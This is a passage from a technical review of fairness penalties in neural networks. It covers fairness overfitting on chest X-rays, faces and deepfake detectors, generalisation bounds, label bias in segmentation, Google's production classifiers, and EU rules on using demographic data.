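Stopping when the validation classification loss began to rise gave the 4.70%, but stopping when the total loss, including the penalty, began to rise gave 6.80%. Smaller batches helped only in networks barely large enough to fit the data. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding helped little. A team using a penalty on a large network therefore has another setting to tune besides λ.

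### Wider gaps on chest X-rays and new faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, had already reported that penalties could fail or even backfire on new data. They trained networks to detect five conditions in about 223,000 chest X-rays and penalised differences between men and women. They used Padala and Gujar's equalised-odds penalty, which divides by group size instead of cell size. They measured the difference in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions.

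| Training | Gap, training scans | Gap, validation scans | Gap, test scans | Test AUC, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.816 / 0.781 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 | 0.786 / 0.761 |
| Same penalty, computed on held-out scans | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.772 / 0.720 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.847 / 0.843 |

The unpenalised network overfitted, with an AUC of about 0.95 on its training scans and 0.75 on the validation scans. Its fairness gap on the training scans was already close to zero, which left the penalty almost nothing to reduce. Computing the penalty on held-out scans did not help either. Cherepanova and colleagues think the network then overfitted to those scans.

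The near-doubling of the test gap is weak evidence of harm because the test set has only 234 scans. If 25 of the roughly 115 scans from each sex show a given condition, the AUC difference between the sexes for that condition has a standard error of about 0.08. The validation set has nearly 45,000 scans, and its gap was 0.007 with and without the penalty, so the safer conclusion is that the penalty did nothing useful.

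The equal-loss penalty, which equalises the average loss of men and women, narrowed the test gap, from 0.088 to 0.016 in the case of consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung). But the differences between age groups grew. Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, in which the network meets a condition on one attribute by shifting errors onto groups that the condition does not cover. The age comparison appears to rest on the same small test set, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the risk applies to any penalty that covers a single attribute. Kurian and colleagues' worst-group penalty, which covers age, race and sex together, is one way to reduce this risk.

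In face-recognition experiments with a larger test set, Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network to recognise people, then required it to separate women's faces by a wider margin than men's. This changes the classification loss rather than adding a penalty. On new photographs of people in the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. On photographs of 1,000 other people, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. An equal-loss penalty also evened out the training results but did not narrow the test gap much.

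On a separate set of faces with race labels, the wider margin for women also lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Asian faces, which the original model already recognised worst, and by 2.6 points for Indian faces.

Hiding gender in the features did no better. When Cherepanova and colleagues altered men's features until a second network could no longer predict gender, the gap shrank from 4.6 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell for both groups, from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. Altering women's features instead widened the gap to 8.4 points.

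### A bound on fairness overfitting

The 2021 and 2022 experiments show that fairness in training can fail to carry over to new data, but not how large the difference should be. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an upper limit on this difference, which they call the fairness generalisation error and define as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on training data. For equalised odds, the gap is the sum of the soft gaps for the two labels, as in the penalty R.

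Two quantities control the limit: how much the trained model reveals about its training examples, and the size of the smallest label-group cell. In its simplest form, treating the cell sizes as fixed, the bound is

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2n\, I(W;S)}}{n_{\min}+2},$$

where n is the number of training examples, n_min is the size of the smallest cell and I(W; S) is the mutual information between the model's weights W and the training set S. A model that ignores its training data has I(W; S) = 0 and cannot overfit. The smallest cell matters because replacing one example there can change the measured gap most.

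In the toxicity data, n is 1,500 and the smallest cell has 100 comments, so the bound is 0.54 times the square root of the mutual information. If the four cells had 375 comments each, the factor would be 0.15, making the bound almost four times tighter for the same amount of memorisation.

This form is of little use as a guarantee. Keeping the error below 0.05 on the unbalanced data would require the weights to contain at most about 0.01 bits of information about 1,500 comments, far less than any useful classifier learns. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive tighter versions. They draw examples in pairs, randomly choose which member of each pair goes into training, and measure how much information the model's fairness loss gives about those choices. If the model treats training and test examples alike, the loss gives no information about the choices and the bound is zero.

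The bounds were tested on COMPAS and Adult with small networks, using plain training, three demographic-parity methods, an equalised-odds penalty and an equal-opportunity penalty. Each plotted point summarises 1,050 training runs, so this evidence is much steadier than the X-ray results. On COMPAS, every fairness method had a gap between training and test fairness, which was largest with few training examples. Some methods reduced the gap slightly, but others widened it, in some cases doubling it. The bounds closely followed the measured gaps.

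The theory also suggests drawing half of every batch from each group as a remedy. Laakom and colleagues tested this for demographic parity. With 2,500 training examples from COMPAS and gender as the attribute, balancing cut the test gap of a soft-gap penalty from 0.026 to 0.003 and that of a penalty on statistical dependence from 0.098 to 0.008. The gap for a third method, based on mutual information, fell only from 0.136 to 0.126, so the tenfold improvement they highlight does not hold for every method. The matching remedy for equalised odds would be to balance batches across all four combinations of label and group, which they did not try.

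### What this means for contrastive losses

Cherepanova, Veldanda, Laakom and their colleagues did not train with a contrastive loss, so their results concern penalties and related changes to the classifier's loss. In the earlier text and photograph experiments, both constructions sometimes narrowed the gap substantially on held-out data, so fairness overfitting is not inevitable. Shen and colleagues, for example, trained only two small layers on frozen encoders, and those layers probably could not fit every training label.

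Some fairness terms also continue to affect training after the network has fitted the labels. Kurian and colleagues' worst-group penalty reaches zero only when positives score well above negatives, so it can remain above zero even when every example is on the correct side of the threshold. FSCL depends on similarities between representations, so it can remain active even when the network classifies the training set perfectly. To tell whether these terms leave a smaller gap on new data than an ordinary penalty does, one would have to compare training and test gaps for both kinds of loss.

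### Deepfake detectors on other datasets

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, but a deployed classifier also receives data from other sources. *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with detectors of faked faces. The researchers trained on one collection, FaceForensics++, and tested on three others, with six groups defined by gender and race. They measured fairness with Skew, which is zero when there is no disparity between groups and rises with disparity, rather than with an equalised-odds gap.

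The table gives Skew and then AUC in percent. Xception and CADDM are ordinary detectors. FG is an earlier method that uses contrastive learning across demographic groups, and DAID is Cheng and colleagues' method.

| Detector | FaceForensics++ | DFDC | DFD | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.18 / 97.9 | 2.22 / 60.6 | 0.56 / 80.7 | 0.60 / 70.9 |
| CADDM | 0.22 / 99.2 | 2.18 / 63.8 | 0.55 / 88.6 | 0.39 / 81.8 |
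| FG | – | 1.93 / 60.1 | 0.45 / 80.4 | 0.50 / 68.3 |
| CADDM with DAID | 0.12 / 99.3 | 1.46 / 66.9 | 0.26 / 91.2 | 0.29 / 84.4 |

Xception's disparity was 12 times larger on DFDC than on FaceForensics++. The ranking of the two ordinary detectors also reversed on unseen data. CADDM had the larger Skew on the training source but the smaller one on all three other datasets.

FG, the contrastive method, had a smaller Skew than Xception on all three new datasets, but its AUC was 0.3 to 2.6 points lower. This is modest evidence that a contrastive term can reduce disparity on unfamiliar data. However, EfficientNet, another ordinary detector, had a smaller Skew than FG on two of the datasets, so the choice of network mattered about as much as the fairness method.

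DAID gives examples from rare groups more weight, normalises the features within each group, and adds a loss that pulls together examples with the same label from different groups. This loss resembles the cross-group positives of FSCL but has no negatives. Adding only this loss to CADDM cut Skew on DFDC from 2.18 to 1.75 and raised AUC by 1.6 points, about as much as reweighting alone. The normalisation, as Cheng and colleagues write it, requires each face's group, which may not be available when a detector is in use.

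Cheng and colleagues argue that fairness causes better generalisation. In a test with two network types, reweighting the training data raised AUC by 2.35 points after they adjusted for the network and the demographic group. However, reweighting can improve AUC directly by giving the network more varied examples to learn from, so the experiment supports reweighting but does not show that fairness itself caused the gain.

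### A penalty computed from biased labels

Every penalty so far is computed as if the recorded labels were correct, and the theory of biased labels predicts problems when they are not. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, using a task in which the network marks the pixels that belong to an object. In their most controlled experiment, the objects were faces. They shrank the outlines in half of the women's photographs, left the men's unchanged, and trained with a soft-rate equalised-odds penalty on the pixels. Because they kept the original outlines, they could measure the results against correct labels.

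They also used microscope images of cells, tinting one group of images and giving it coarser outlines. In photographs of skin lesions, they gave half of the darker-skinned group looser outlines. The table shows the percentage overlap between predicted and correct regions, followed by the gap between groups in percentage points.

| Training | Faces | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 93.1 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 4.4 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
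| Equalised-odds penalty | 93.0 / 5.7 | 91.9 / 3.6 | 79.8 / 13.9 |
| Parikh and colleagues' method | 96.8 / 0.5 | 91.8 / 3.6 | 85.8 / 6.7 |

When Parikh and colleagues shrank the recorded outlines of all the women in a set of face images, the penalty cut the gap on a related overlap measure only from 12.19 points to 12.12. The penalty compares each prediction with the recorded outline, so a prediction that copies a woman's shrunken outline counts as correct.

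The penalty did better on cells, where the coarse outlines were only about 4% larger. The improvement on skin lesions is less clear because that dataset has no single correct outline, and it also involved levelling down. If the overall figure averages all the photographs, the overlap for lighter skin must have fallen, since both the average and the lighter group's lead over it fell.

Parikh and colleagues' alternative learns a separate adjustment of the features for each group during training, then applies the adjustment from the group with the cleaner labels to everyone at prediction time. On faces, this removed nearly all of the gap, but someone must know or correctly guess which group has the cleaner labels. If all groups have biased labels, the method reproduces the bias.

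A team with only the recorded, biased outlines could easily have rejected this method, because its gap measured against them was 12.0 points, compared with 11.5 for ordinary training. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap on recorded outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, even though the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

### Google's production classifiers

Published accounts of penalties in real products are much less detailed than the experiments. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. The system acts against items that score above a threshold, so a false positive harms the user behind the item.

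The original model wrongly acted against items from one group of users 5.3 times as often as against items from everyone else. For a second group, the ratio was 2.18. False negatives appeared to be rarer for both groups, although the data was too limited to measure this well. A model that scores a whole group too high produces more false positives and fewer false negatives for that group. Lowering those scores would reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

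Beutel and colleagues therefore worked on only one half of equalised odds, the false positive rate. Their penalty is the absolute correlation between a model's scores and group membership among items that follow the policy:

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\,|\operatorname{Corr}(\hat{p}, S \mid Y = 0)|$$

This correlation is 0.58 for the four negatives in the batch of eight. Unlike the soft gap, it does not shrink if training halves every score, so the model cannot lower the penalty that way.

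Beutel and colleagues also questioned which items should be compared when measuring false positive rates. Human raters disagreed more often about items from one group, which had more borderline cases under the policy. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of borderline items and 2% of clear ones, whoever posted them. If 40% of one group's acceptable items are borderline and 10% of everyone else's are, the false positive rates are 13.2% and 4.8%, although the classifier treats equally difficult items alike. Their measure, conditional equality, compares groups among items with the same average human rating. This controls for differences in difficulty, but it would not detect unfair ratings. They assume that the raters are unbiased and acknowledge that this is hard to check.

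Both adversarial training and the correlation penalty narrowed the false positive gap on the production model, and the penalty was easier to train reliably. A larger model also improved fairness without any penalty. Beutel and colleagues did not disclose the product, the policy or the two groups. They also removed the vertical scales from their plots because the results were sensitive, so readers can't tell how far the gap fell or how much performance was lost.

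An overlapping Google team introduced MinDiff later that year. In *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) compared penalties on an academic dataset and then applied their kernel version to two large industrial systems. The abstract reports improvements in both systems but does not name them or give figures.

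Google included MinDiff in the responsible-AI toolkit for TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, so other teams can use it without writing their own implementation. Veldanda and colleagues' warning about large networks therefore matters in practice. Google's later experiment with PaLM 2 S gave actual error ratios, but on a public benchmark rather than a live product. None of these accounts involves a contrastive loss.

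### Group labels and EU law

Google's production system could not use group-specific thresholds because users' demographics were not reliably available when it made decisions. Beutel and colleagues used demographic information volunteered by a small number of users, but only for training and evaluation. Volunteers may differ from other users, so closing the gap for them may not close it for everyone.

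Prediction penalties and fair contrastive losses both need group labels for at least some of the training data, and Park and colleagues' results on celebrity photographs worsened as those labels became scarcer. Collecting the labels can be legally difficult in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, but using them still requires an ordinary legal basis.

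Article 10(5) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. A team that retrains its model regularly would need to justify keeping the group labels between runs.

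The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary comment moderation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them. A team outside the high-risk categories should check whether that amendment is in force, since without it the team would need one of the GDPR's general exceptions.
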